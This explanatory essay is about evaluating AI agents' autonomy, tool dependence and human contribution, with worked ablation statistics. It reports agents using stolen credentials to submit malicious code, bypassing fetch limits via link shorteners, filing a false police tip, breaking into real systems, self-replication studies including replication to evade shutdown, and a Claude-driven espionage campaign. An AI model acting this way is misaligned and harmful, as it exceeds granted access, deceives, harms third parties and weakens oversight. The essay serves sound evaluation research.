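The transcripts also show that approval can differ from authorization. One agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocuous description. A later automated review found that other agents on the board had approved this. They had no authority over the repository, so their approval did not authorize the submission, but a trace that recorded only "approved" would suggest that it did.

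The main facts of the incident are well supported because separate records agree. The investigators connected nearly all of the sampled board messages to agents in the transcripts, and the transcripts match Hugging Face's account that it cut the agents off on 13 July. Rates of particular behaviours are less certain because the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors. The evidence is weakest for the period before 7 July, from which the investigators saw only one transcript. They relied on OpenAI's word that nothing critical was missing from that period.

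### What outside evaluators need

At the end of their first visit, Wijk and colleagues had hundreds of transcripts but could not tell how representative they were. To check a developer's finding, an outsider needs to know how the developer selected the traces and needs either a list of all the runs or an outside record for estimating what is missing. Wijk and colleagues also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could come back with new requests. Without those requests, they would have published on the basis of 30% of the activity.

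Few evaluators get this much access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

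Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside tests have often covered only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for signs that they work against their developers, wants evaluators to work inside the company developing the model, with the same access as employees.

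METR published its approach to risk assessment in October 2026. Under this approach, the company being assessed can redact non-public information, but METR can disclose that the company did so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The same month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members had company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

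The first results of this access come from METR, which read a private version of Anthropic's published report on the risks of automating AI research, along with other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

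METR published a heavily redacted assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table lets readers see how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found this pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

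Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement that lets staff of this nonprofit research lab use a handful of models for six weeks and read selected evaluations, safety documents and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

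The ban on results about internal models is a serious limit, because an unreleased model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Under Transluce's terms, the public would not have learned what that model's transcripts contained.

The right to describe the limits of the work soon mattered. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had announced that six of its staff would study OpenAI's models for four months, throughout training, testing and internal use. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly too far to allow any definite finding. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI now took the scope to be "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026)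 reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterization.

### Whether to publish traces

If evaluators published their traces, anyone could repeat the analysis. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, also argues for transparency because the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra adds that companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that an auditor could verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

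Publishing traces can also spoil the test. A trace of a successful run contains the task and usually a working solution. Once it is online, developers may collect it with other training data, and the next model may pass by recalling the solution, which evaluators call contamination. Evaluators can limit this by publishing only traces from tasks they no longer use, but readers learn less about current models from those traces.

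Traces from real work can contain private information. The bakery trace includes the password to the owner's hosting account, and the traces of an agent that answers customers will contain names, addresses and complaints throughout. Removing a password is easy, but removing everything that could identify a customer is much harder. Heavy editing can also delete the details that explain why an agent acted as it did.

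Developers also keep some information secret. Anthropic says some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. OpenAI allowed the investigators of the Hugging Face incident to publish only 30 excerpts of the agents' raw written reasoning, although their private report had over 100. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases.

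The usual proposal is gated access, in which vetted evaluators read the full traces and publish their conclusions with as much evidence as the company allows. This protects passwords, test tasks and trade secrets. But the public must then trust the evaluator instead of the developer, and the evaluator depends on the developer for future invitations. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, although they stand by their conclusions. Transluce says that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public transparency, and plans to continue its fully public research alongside them.

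## Separating the agent's ability from its tools and permissions

A complete trace of the bakery job would show that the agent uploaded a page, but not how much the upload depended on access to the command line and the owner's password. To find that out, an evaluator has to consider what the same agent would have done without them and, where possible, run it again without them.

### Listing what the agent had

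The evaluator first lists every tool and permission the job relied on, marks where each one first appears in the trace, and decides which steps would have been impossible without it. For the bakery job, the list might look like this.

| Tool or permission | Use in the trace | What would happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| File editor | Entry 3 | The agent could create the page from the command line instead |
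| Command line | Entries 5 and 8 | No upload, since the editor only writes files on the agent's own machine |
| Internet connection | Entries 5 and 8 | No upload |
| Login for the hosting account | Entries 5 and 8 | No page at the bakery's own address |
| Control of the bakery's web address | Entry 7, by the owner | The server would keep rejecting the upload |
| Limit of 30 steps | Throughout | A somewhat lower limit would probably change nothing |

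Control of the web address belongs in the inventory because the job depended on it and someone else had to use it. It is easy to leave out because the agent never had it.

The last column contains guesses. An agent may find a route the evaluator didn't think of, or fail because it lacks something that looked optional. Tools missing from the inventory also matter. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which adding a missing tool raised performance by more than 10%.

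### Taking one tool away

An evaluator can measure how much an agent relies on a tool with an ablation, which compares the agent's success rate with and without the tool. In an invented example, an agent that has to find errors in a company's accounts succeeds in 18 of 30 runs with a tool that runs code and in 3 of 30 without it. The success rates are 0.60 and 0.10, so the difference is 0.50.

The uncertainty in the difference comes from both sets of runs. Its standard error is

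√(0.60 × 0.40/30 + 0.10 × 0.90/30) ≈ 0.105.

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.29 to 0.71. The tool clearly helps, but 60 runs are too few to tell whether it adds 30 percentage points or 70. The approximation is rough when one group has only three successes. Newcombe's method, which is more accurate for small counts, gives 0.26 to 0.67. Both intervals are too narrow if the runs repeat only a few tasks.

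The difference of 0.50 describes how much this agent's success falls when it loses this tool on these tasks, and it would probably change with a different model. It is not the tool's share of the credit. Counted that way, the tool would account for five-sixths of the agent's success (0.50 out of 0.60), but the model would account for all of it, because the tool would find no errors without a model to operate it, and the two shares would add up to more than the whole.

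The comparison is fair only if nothing else changes, including the tasks, the budget and the model version. The evaluator has to delete the tool from the agent's instructions as well as from the scaffold, or the agent will waste steps calling a tool that isn't there. The evaluator should also closely read the traces of the three successes without the tool. If the agent did the calculations in its written reasoning, the tool was convenient but unnecessary for those tasks. If it found another program that runs code, the ablation didn't remove its ability to run code.

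### Tools and permissions that work only together

Removing or adding one item at a time can give misleading results when two items depend on each other. Suppose an evaluator runs the bakery job 30 times under each of four conditions, with the web address confirmed in advance. The numbers are again invented.

| | Without the login | With the login |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the command line** | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
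| **With the command line** | 0 of 30 | 21 of 30 |

When an agent has neither the command line nor the login, adding only one of them doesn't improve its success rate, so both look useless. When it has both, removing either one lowers its success rate from 0.70 to zero. These two losses add up to 1.40, which is twice the success rate the agent had with both.

In the full two-by-two design, the command line adds 0.70 when the agent has the login and nothing when it doesn't. The difference between those two effects, called the interaction, is 0.70, so all of the gain comes from combining the command line with the login. This matters for safety decisions because a developer could test a new tool in an environment without accounts, find that it adds nothing, and release it to customers who have accounts.

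Evaluators can make the opposite mistake when one resource can substitute for another. If an agent can look up a fact in a stored manual or on the web, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both might stop the agent completely. An evaluator who removes items one at a time would conclude that the agent needs neither.

Testing every combination soon takes too many runs. Ten items have 1,024 combinations, so running each one 30 times would take 30,720 runs. The marked trace shows which items the agent used in the same step and which could have replaced each other, so evaluators can test just those pairs.

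### Claims that AI systems can copy themselves

Self-replication means that an AI system makes a working copy of itself. Evaluators test for it because people might find it hard to shut down a system that could spread between computers by itself. The result depends heavily on resources, because a copy needs the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the scaffold's code and a computer powerful enough to run them.

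In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two AI systems had replicated themselves. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* describes agents built on two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. A run succeeded if it ended with a separate, running copy that had the same functions. The Llama agent succeeded in 5 of 10 runs and the Qwen agent in 9 of 10, with no human help after the first instruction. Ten runs each are too few to rank the two models, but they show that both could do the task as the researchers had set it.

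The test supplied most of what a copy needs. The weights and the code were in the agent's working folder, the agent had a command line, and the machine could run two copies at once. The agent was told to replicate, so it didn't have to come up with the goal. It still had to work out what the system consisted of, start a second one and deal with errors, which was hard for these models. In three runs, the Llama agent never worked out how to replicate, and it sometimes started a dummy program in place of the copy's model. In another failed run, an agent shut down the program that was running its own model.

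Pan and colleagues chose open models because an agent built on a commercial model, such as OpenAI's o1, can reach that model only through the company's servers. Any copy of the agent would depend on the same servers and would stop working when the company switched them off. A more capable model would therefore fail this test if the agent couldn't access its weights, even though a weaker open model passed.

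Pan and colleagues also reported that a system had used replication to avoid being shut down. For that demonstration, they assumed that a bad actor had added code to detect the shutdown and instruct the system to replicate first. The agent did the copying, but it did not have to detect the shutdown or decide to replicate. The demonstration is evidence that someone could build such a system, but not that the agent wanted to survive.

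The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took a different approach in April 2025 with RepliBench, a benchmark that splits replication into component abilities and tests them separately. One of these is the agent's ability to obtain its own computing power, which the Fudan test had provided. But RepliBench tests these abilities in a simplified, controlled setting. A test of a single step also has to provide whatever the earlier steps would have produced, so an agent could do well on every component and still fail to combine them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes several of the abilities as improving, but "only in controlled, simplified environments", and labels this group of tasks "simplified self-replication".

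The Fudan group's follow-up paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), presents its end-to-end test as an advance on evaluations that use subtasks. It is an advance in that the agent has to connect the steps. But the test began after the hardest things to obtain were already in place, so it didn't measure whether the agent could obtain them.

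Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated how well 19 studies supported their conclusions. They judged the Fudan study to be weak evidence for autonomous replication and RepliBench to be weak evidence against it, and they called the overall evidence "speculative" because the two conflicted. Much of this conflict disappears once each claim specifies the agent's resources, because an agent that can copy itself when it has the weights and hardware may still be unable to obtain the hardware on its own. Uuk and colleagues describe the studies as complementary, one testing depth and the other breadth. They add that neither showed an agent replicating for long through a realistic series of obstacles.

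*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) later tested agents without telling them to replicate. It gave them ordinary operational goals, such as balancing the load on a group of servers, and access to file systems, manuals and past logs. It scored them on milestones, from analysing the goal to deciding to replicate and creating a working copy. This test is better evidence of what agents tend to do than the Fudan test. But running extra copies of a program is a normal way to handle more traffic, so a copy may show only that the agent was doing its job with the access it had.

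These results describe models that are now well behind the most capable ones. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) made obtaining one of the missing permissions part of the task. Its agents had to break into another machine before they could copy their own weights and scaffold to it and run the copy. The paper measures only whether an agent can replicate if it tries, not whether it would try.

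Five months later, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when connecting them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. The researchers expected small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. This matters for the inventory because small models can run on cheap devices, which makes the computing power that the Fudan test had to supply much easier to find.

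The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports critics' objections that the experiments were simplified and that the controlling model ran elsewhere, so the results didn't show self-replication. If the controlling model runs on a separate machine, the test is supplying that machine as a resource. Evaluators could settle how much it matters with an ablation, switching the machine off once the first copy is running and checking whether that copy can make another. If it can't, the test has shown that a model can install models on other devices, which is a considerable ability but different from self-replication.

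By late 2026, capable models could replicate end to end in simplified tests, including one where the agent itself had to gain access to the target. The tests don't show how long replication would last against people trying to stop it, or whether an agent would start replicating without being told to.

### Intended access and actual access

An inventory written from the test's design lists the access that the evaluators meant to give, which can differ from the access the agent actually has. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several such cases on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. They also used link-shortening services to get past limits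 in their tool for fetching web pages. An inventory based on the design would have listed those limits, even though they didn't hold for shortened links.

In the best-known case, on 18 July 2026, a loosely worded task had Claude Haiku 4.5 inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

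According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the agent's instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions" in general. Most of the prohibited actions need an account, a payment card or someone's details, but the tip form needed none of these. Anyone with a browser could submit it, so a browser connected to the live internet gave the agent all the access it needed.

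The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police then found it in the website's tip records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it. The agent had changed an outside system by adding an entry to its records, but the tip never had its intended effect of getting an investigator's attention.

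Anthropic said that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact", which is a fair description of the outcome. In Philadelphia, though, the false tip had no effect because it was marked as spam, and the agent had no part in that. The same submission to a site with weaker screening might have taken up detectives' time. A useful record includes the action, its effect and whatever came between them, because recording only the effect would miss the false tip and recording only the action would overstate the harm.

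How an agent got access it wasn't meant to have also affects what evaluators can infer about its ability. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* separates escapes, where a model exploits a flaw in a sandbox (a closed-off test environment) to reach systems outside it, from misconfigurations, where the sandbox was set up wrongly. Anthropic found no escapes in recent internal evaluations that it ran inside its sandbox tooling. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems. An escape is evidence of skill, because the agent gained access it hadn't been given. Using an open connection takes much less skill, and mainly shows what the evaluators left open and what the agent was inclined to do with it.

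An agent can show considerable skill even when it got internet access through someone else's mistake. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Because the models were already online but still had to break into the systems they reached, an accurate report would credit them with the break-ins but not with getting onto the internet.

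Evaluators can find many of these gaps before a run by running checks from inside the agent's environment. They can try to open an outside address, list the accounts that the stored passwords unlock, and send a harmless test form to a page they own. After the run, they can compare the addresses in the network log with those in the inventory. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

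Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its October report "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task as given. This complicates ablations such as removing a permission to see how much the agent needs it, because the agent may look for another way to get the same access. If it finds one, its success rate barely falls, and the permission looks unimportant even though the agent has replaced it with unauthorized access. The evaluator has to read the runs that succeeded without the permission before comparing success rates with and without it.

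### Rating the code without running the agent

Running an agent to find out what it can reach costs money and, as the Philadelphia case shows, can affect strangers. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) propose instead reading the orchestration code, the part of the scaffold that connects the model to its tools, other agents and the user. They tried this on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents.

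They rate an application's autonomy as lower, middle or higher on two aspects, impact and oversight. Impact covers the actions the agents can take and the environment they run in. Oversight covers how the code arranges the agents' interactions, how often the agents consult a person, and what a person can see of their work.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code |
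| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and to the machine it runs on |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | No set end to the interactions |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs |

Many of the ratings come from settings in the code. For example, one AutoGen setting controls whether an agent asks for human input always, only when it is about to finish, or never. Another controls whether the code the agent writes runs inside a container, a walled-off part of the computer. A container protects the machine, but by default the agent can still reach the internet from inside it.

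Three researchers rated ten applications. Eight got the highest rating for actions, and seven got the highest for environment. Seven applications included agents that never consult the user, and all ten had at least some logs. Most developers kept AutoGen's default settings, but one application consistently overrode them to run code outside the container. A framework's default settings can therefore affect how much access many agents have.

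The raters agreed reasonably well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.67 for orchestration and 0.65 for human involvement, but only 0.30 for actions. The low agreement on actions is a serious weakness for anyone compiling an inventory, which must first list what the agent can do. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, so the main settings don't show everything an agent can do.

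Code inspection also misses anything that arises only during a run. Cihon and colleagues give as examples unexpected behaviour, adaptation to what users say, dependence on outside data or networks, and the effects of an agent's actions on its later options. The human-input setting can also mislead, because one agent may talk to the user while it runs several others that never do.

The method rates the access that the code provides, and the ratings depend very little on the model. Replacing a weak model with a strong one would leave every rating the same, even if the agent went from failing every task to completing every task. Inspecting the code also cannot show that someone connected the wrong cable or misunderstood a contract, as in the tests where Anthropic's models reached the internet. An inspection of the agent in the Philadelphia case might have given a useful warning that it had a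 browser with live access and no human check, but it could not have predicted a false tip about a murder.

Code inspection is therefore a good way to draft the inventory, especially when there are too many applications to run each one. The traces then show which of the listed items the agent uses, and ablations show which it needs.

### People depend on tools too

One could object that this holds agents to an unfair standard. A surgeon needs an operating theatre and an accountant needs access to a client's books, but nobody concludes that they lack ability. By the same reasoning, if an agent publishes a page with a command line and a password, needing them shouldn't count against it.

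The objection is right about skill. The bakery agent doesn't become worse at making web pages when the owner changes the password, and an ablation that removes the login measures how important the login is. But subtracting the effect of each tool and calling the remainder the agent's true ability would be a mistake. A model without tools can only produce text, so by this method no agent would have any ability to act.

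But people who ask about autonomous capability often want to know what an agent could do in other settings, where nobody has prepared the tools. The comparison with people is less helpful here. An accountant's employer routinely provides access, and the accountant can buy a laptop, sign a contract or show a passport. An agent may have no money or legal identity. ARC had to give GPT-4 a debit card and a TaskRabbit login before it could hire anyone.

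Evaluators should report capability for a named configuration and say how easily an agent could obtain the parts they supplied. Kirgis and colleagues note that a limit on an agent's token budget can cause different problems depending on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. If it is supposed to measure general skill at cyberattacks, a budget that stops the agent early makes the score wrong. If it is supposed to measure one combination of model, scaffold and budget, the score is right but may not apply to other combinations. Readers can tell which of these a score is meant to measure when the report names the configuration.

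Some tools and permissions are much easier for an agent to obtain than others. An agent with an internet connection can download free software in one step. Renting computing power takes money and usually an account in someone's name. The bakery's login has to come from the owner, unless the agent steals it. To replicate itself, an agent built on an open model can download the weights from a public website, while one built on a company's unreleased model would have to get past the company's security. The same copying skill is therefore a more immediate concern in an agent built on an open model.

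Evaluators can also measure whether an agent can obtain resources or access it lacks, by starting some runs without them and making the agent get them as part of the task. RepliBench does this for computing power, and the 2026 hacking study does it for access to another machine. The results go out of date as models improve and the missing resources or access get cheaper, so evaluators should date them.

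A result reported for a specific configuration may be of little use to a company with a different model, scaffold or set of passwords. A long list of conditions can also make an alarming result look like a technicality. Evaluators can reduce these problems by testing both the configuration that people will actually use and a more generous one that a determined user could assemble.

For the bakery job, such a report could state that the agent, with a command line and the hosting login, published the page in 21 of 30 runs after the owner had confirmed the address. Without the login, it published the page in none of 30 runs. The report would also state that only the owner could properly supply the login, and record whether the agent asked for it, gave up or tried to get in some other way.

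## Measuring how much people contributed

The bakery's owner provided a login, chose the job, confirmed the web address and told the agent to try again. An inventory of tools and permissions leaves out most of these contributions, so evaluators need a separate record of what people did.

### Types of human contribution

People can help before a run, during it or afterwards. What they do matters as much as when they do it.

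| Contribution | Usual time | Example from a web page job | Why a trace may not show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Before | Asking for a page with the opening hours | The goal may come from an earlier conversation |
| Choose the method | Before or during | Telling the agent to write a plain page instead of installing shop software | The choice may be built into the scaffold |
| Supply knowledge | Before or during | Mentioning that the bakery closes early on Saturdays | The fact may be in a file or in the model's training data |
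| Approve | During | Allowing the agent to upload the page | The log may show a click but not what the person checked |
| Correct | During or after | Pointing out that the hours are last year's | The person may edit the file directly |
| Select the best result | After | Publishing the best of ten pages | People may keep only the trace of the chosen run |

Help given before a run is easy to overlook. Suppose an agent fails a task twelve times, an engineer rewrites the prompt after each failure, and the agent succeeds on the thirteenth attempt. The final trace contains no interventions, even though the engineer used what they learned from the earlier failures to write its prompt.

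An unreliable agent can look reliable when a person picks the best of several attempts. If an agent succeeds in 20% of independent attempts, a person who runs it ten times and can recognize a success has a 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, chance of getting at least one. Anyone who sees only the selected trace will credit the agent with the whole improvement.

Hints vary in how far they narrow the agent's search. A yes or no answer gives the agent at most one bit of information. Telling it which of 1,000 equally likely files contains a fault gives it about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97). The number of bits is only a rough guide to how much a hint helped, because the agent might have found the file on its own with one quick search. In the TaskRabbit test, a single sentence from the researcher was enough to send GPT-4 back to the worker.

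### Four measures, and a run that is "98% autonomous"

Evaluators can count the human interventions, measure the time or the number of actions between them, calculate the agent's share of all actions, or remove the human input and check whether the result still holds. These measures can lead to completely different conclusions about the same run.

In an invented example, a company asks an agent to find out why its online orders fell in the spring. The trace contains 200 actions, of which the agent took 196. An analyst took the other four:

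1. After 20 actions, the analyst tells the agent to stop studying the advertising and look at returning customers.
2. Later, the analyst tells it to ignore the figures for March, when the visitor counter was broken.
3. The agent blames a price rise, and the analyst rejects this explanation.
4. The agent's final draft offers four possible causes, and the analyst picks a broken login link, which turns out to be correct.

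The analyst chose where to look, which data to trust, which explanation to drop and which one to accept. The company could still call the run 98% autonomous, because the agent took 196 of the 200 actions.

To find out how much these decisions mattered, an evaluator can restore the saved state from just before each one and let the agent decide for itself. Suppose that, in 20 attempts at each decision, the agent chooses as well as the analyst did 10, 8, 12 and 5 times. If the four choices are independent, its chance of getting them all right is

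0.50 × 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.03.

The choices may not be independent, and an agent can sometimes recover from a bad one, so the evaluator should also rerun the whole task without the analyst. Suppose the agent finds the broken link in 1 of 20 runs without the analyst and in 17 of 20 when it receives the analyst's four messages.

| Measure | Result for this run | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
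| Agent's share of actions | 98% | How much each action mattered |
| Number of interventions | 4 | Whether they were formalities or decisive |
| Average stretch between interventions | 49 actions | What the agent achieved in each stretch |
| Success without the human input | 1 of 20 runs, against 17 of 20 with it | Which of the four decisions mattered most |

The share of actions is the weakest of these measures because it depends on how the agent divides up its work. If the agent had read each file in two halves, it would have taken 392 actions and its share would have risen to 99%, without any change in what it or the analyst contributed.

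A count of interventions can also overstate how much people contributed. A person who approves 40 uploads without reading them has intervened 40 times, but the agent would have produced the same result without the approvals. They still matter for authorization, but they provide little evidence of the agent's ability.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the time each task takes is also becoming harder to measure, because many software developers now run agents on several tasks at once. If nobody intervened for an hour, the developer may have been busy with another agent. METR has been exploring automated analysis of transcripts as one alternative.

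Rerunning a task without the human input comes closest to measuring what people often mean by autonomy. However, if the scaffold waits for a reply that never arrives, the run stops and the evaluator learns only that the scaffold was waiting. A neutral message such as "use your own judgement" keeps the run going without supplying any knowledge. Reruns also cost money, and nobody can rerun a job that has already changed the outside world, so for most real work evaluators have to rely on the other three measures.

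### Anthropic's study of agents in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) applies several of these measures to millions of real interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. The data come from two sources with opposite weaknesses.

One is Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software uses its models. It covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests into a session. Anthropic therefore examined 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls one at a time, each with the instructions and conversation that came before it. This can show what an agent did at one moment, but not how its actions combined over a session.

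The other source is Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Anthropic can follow whole Claude Code sessions and see when the agent stopped, what it asked and when the user interrupted. But this data covers only one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software.

For Claude Code, the main measure was the length of a turn, which runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. For the API, Anthropic had Claude judge whether a person was involved in each tool call. Claude also rated the agent's autonomy from 1 (following explicit instructions) to 10 (operating independently). Anthropic treats these ratings as useful for comparing actions but not as precise measurements.

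| Measure | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | Claude Code | About 45 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile of turn length | Claude Code | From under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026 |
| Human interventions per session | Claude Code, Anthropic's staff | From 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025 |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | Claude Code | About 20% for new users, over 40% by a user's 750th session |
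| Turns that the user interrupts | Claude Code | About 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
| Tool calls with some human involvement | API | 73% overall, 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones |

The typical turn stayed under a minute throughout. The growth that attracted attention was in the longest turns, which make up one in a thousand.

Evaluators need to define what counts as an intervention, as the figures on approvals and interruptions show. New users tend to approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users therefore intervene more than new users if only interruptions count, but probably much less if approvals count too. Anthropic interprets the change with experience as a shift from checking every step to monitoring, although experienced users may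 also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

Anthropic also classified why Claude stopped and why users interrupted it. When Claude stopped by itself, the most common reason (35%) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. In another 12% of these stops it asked for missing credentials or access, and in 11% it asked for approval. When users interrupted, 32% of the time they were supplying missing technical context or corrections. Many of these pauses therefore let people choose the method or supply knowledge, which can affect the outcome far more than a routine approval. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks.

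Anthropic treats the 73% figure for human involvement as an upper bound, because Claude sometimes classified people as involved when they weren't. For example, an agent that moderates comments receives text from people who aren't directing it. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it classified nobody as involved. The bound covers only involvement that is visible around the tool call. A customer may also have staff who review the agent's work later, in systems Anthropic can't see.

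### Why a long uninterrupted run is not a measure of ability

An agent can work for 45 minutes without a pause only if it is capable of doing so and the user allows it. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so a long turn may simply mean that the user changed a setting. The user may trust the agent after months of good results, or may just have been away from the computer.

Turns can even get shorter as models improve, because a better model may finish the same job sooner. A faster version of the same model, or a product that divides the work among sub-agents, can also shorten them. A slow agent that repeats its mistakes for an hour would score higher on turn length than one that solves the problem in ten minutes.

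Anthropic's data fit this explanation. The longest turns grew smoothly from October to January, whereas they should have jumped whenever a new model came out if ability alone were responsible. From mid-January they became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this may be because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks.

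Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". For comparison, it cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing this figure directly with the length of a turn, because METR's figure measures how long a person would take.

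The data from Anthropic's own staff are better evidence for the overhang, because Claude's success rate on the hardest category of tasks doubled while interventions per session fell. But Claude rated both the difficulty and the success of these tasks, and nobody reran them without the remaining 3.3 interventions per session. Claude could have become more independent on average while still depending on one decisive correction per session.

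Anthropic has since studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, partly to learn whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. If less expert users get equally good results on similar tasks, that would suggest the agent depends less on the knowledge they supply.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) attributes a much larger share of the work to an agent. It describes how a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code to target roughly 30 organizations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that the AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently.

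The people in the group chose the targets and built the framework that divided the work among copies of Claude. They also decided when to move from gathering information to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and what data to take. As in the example of the 200 actions, people set the goal and authorized every serious escalation, but here the agents did a great deal of skilled work between those decisions.

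The full report applies the 80 to 90% figure to "tactical" work, which excludes decisions such as choosing a target. It puts the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort". These are percentages of different totals, even though the two ranges add up to 100%. In a shorter public version, Anthropic applied the 80 to 90% to the whole campaign, which is a much stronger claim.

Anthropic doesn't define a unit for either total. It gives working times for two example operations. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. These times put the human share at under 1% to about 14%, mostly below the stated 10 to 20%. Total effort may therefore include other work, such as preparing the framework, or the estimate may be a rough judgement rather than an exact count.

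Anthropic bases its estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. At its peak, the campaign made several requests per second, so nobody can have typed each one. But ordinary software can also send requests that quickly, and the group's framework kept track of progress, moved the operation from one phase to the next and combined the results. The pace therefore doesn't show which decisions the model made and which ones programmers had already built into the framework.

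Anthropic could also see only how the group used Claude. If the operators spent days choosing targets, testing the framework or working with other tools, none of that would appear in its records. An estimate based only on an AI provider's records will therefore tend to understate how much people contributed.

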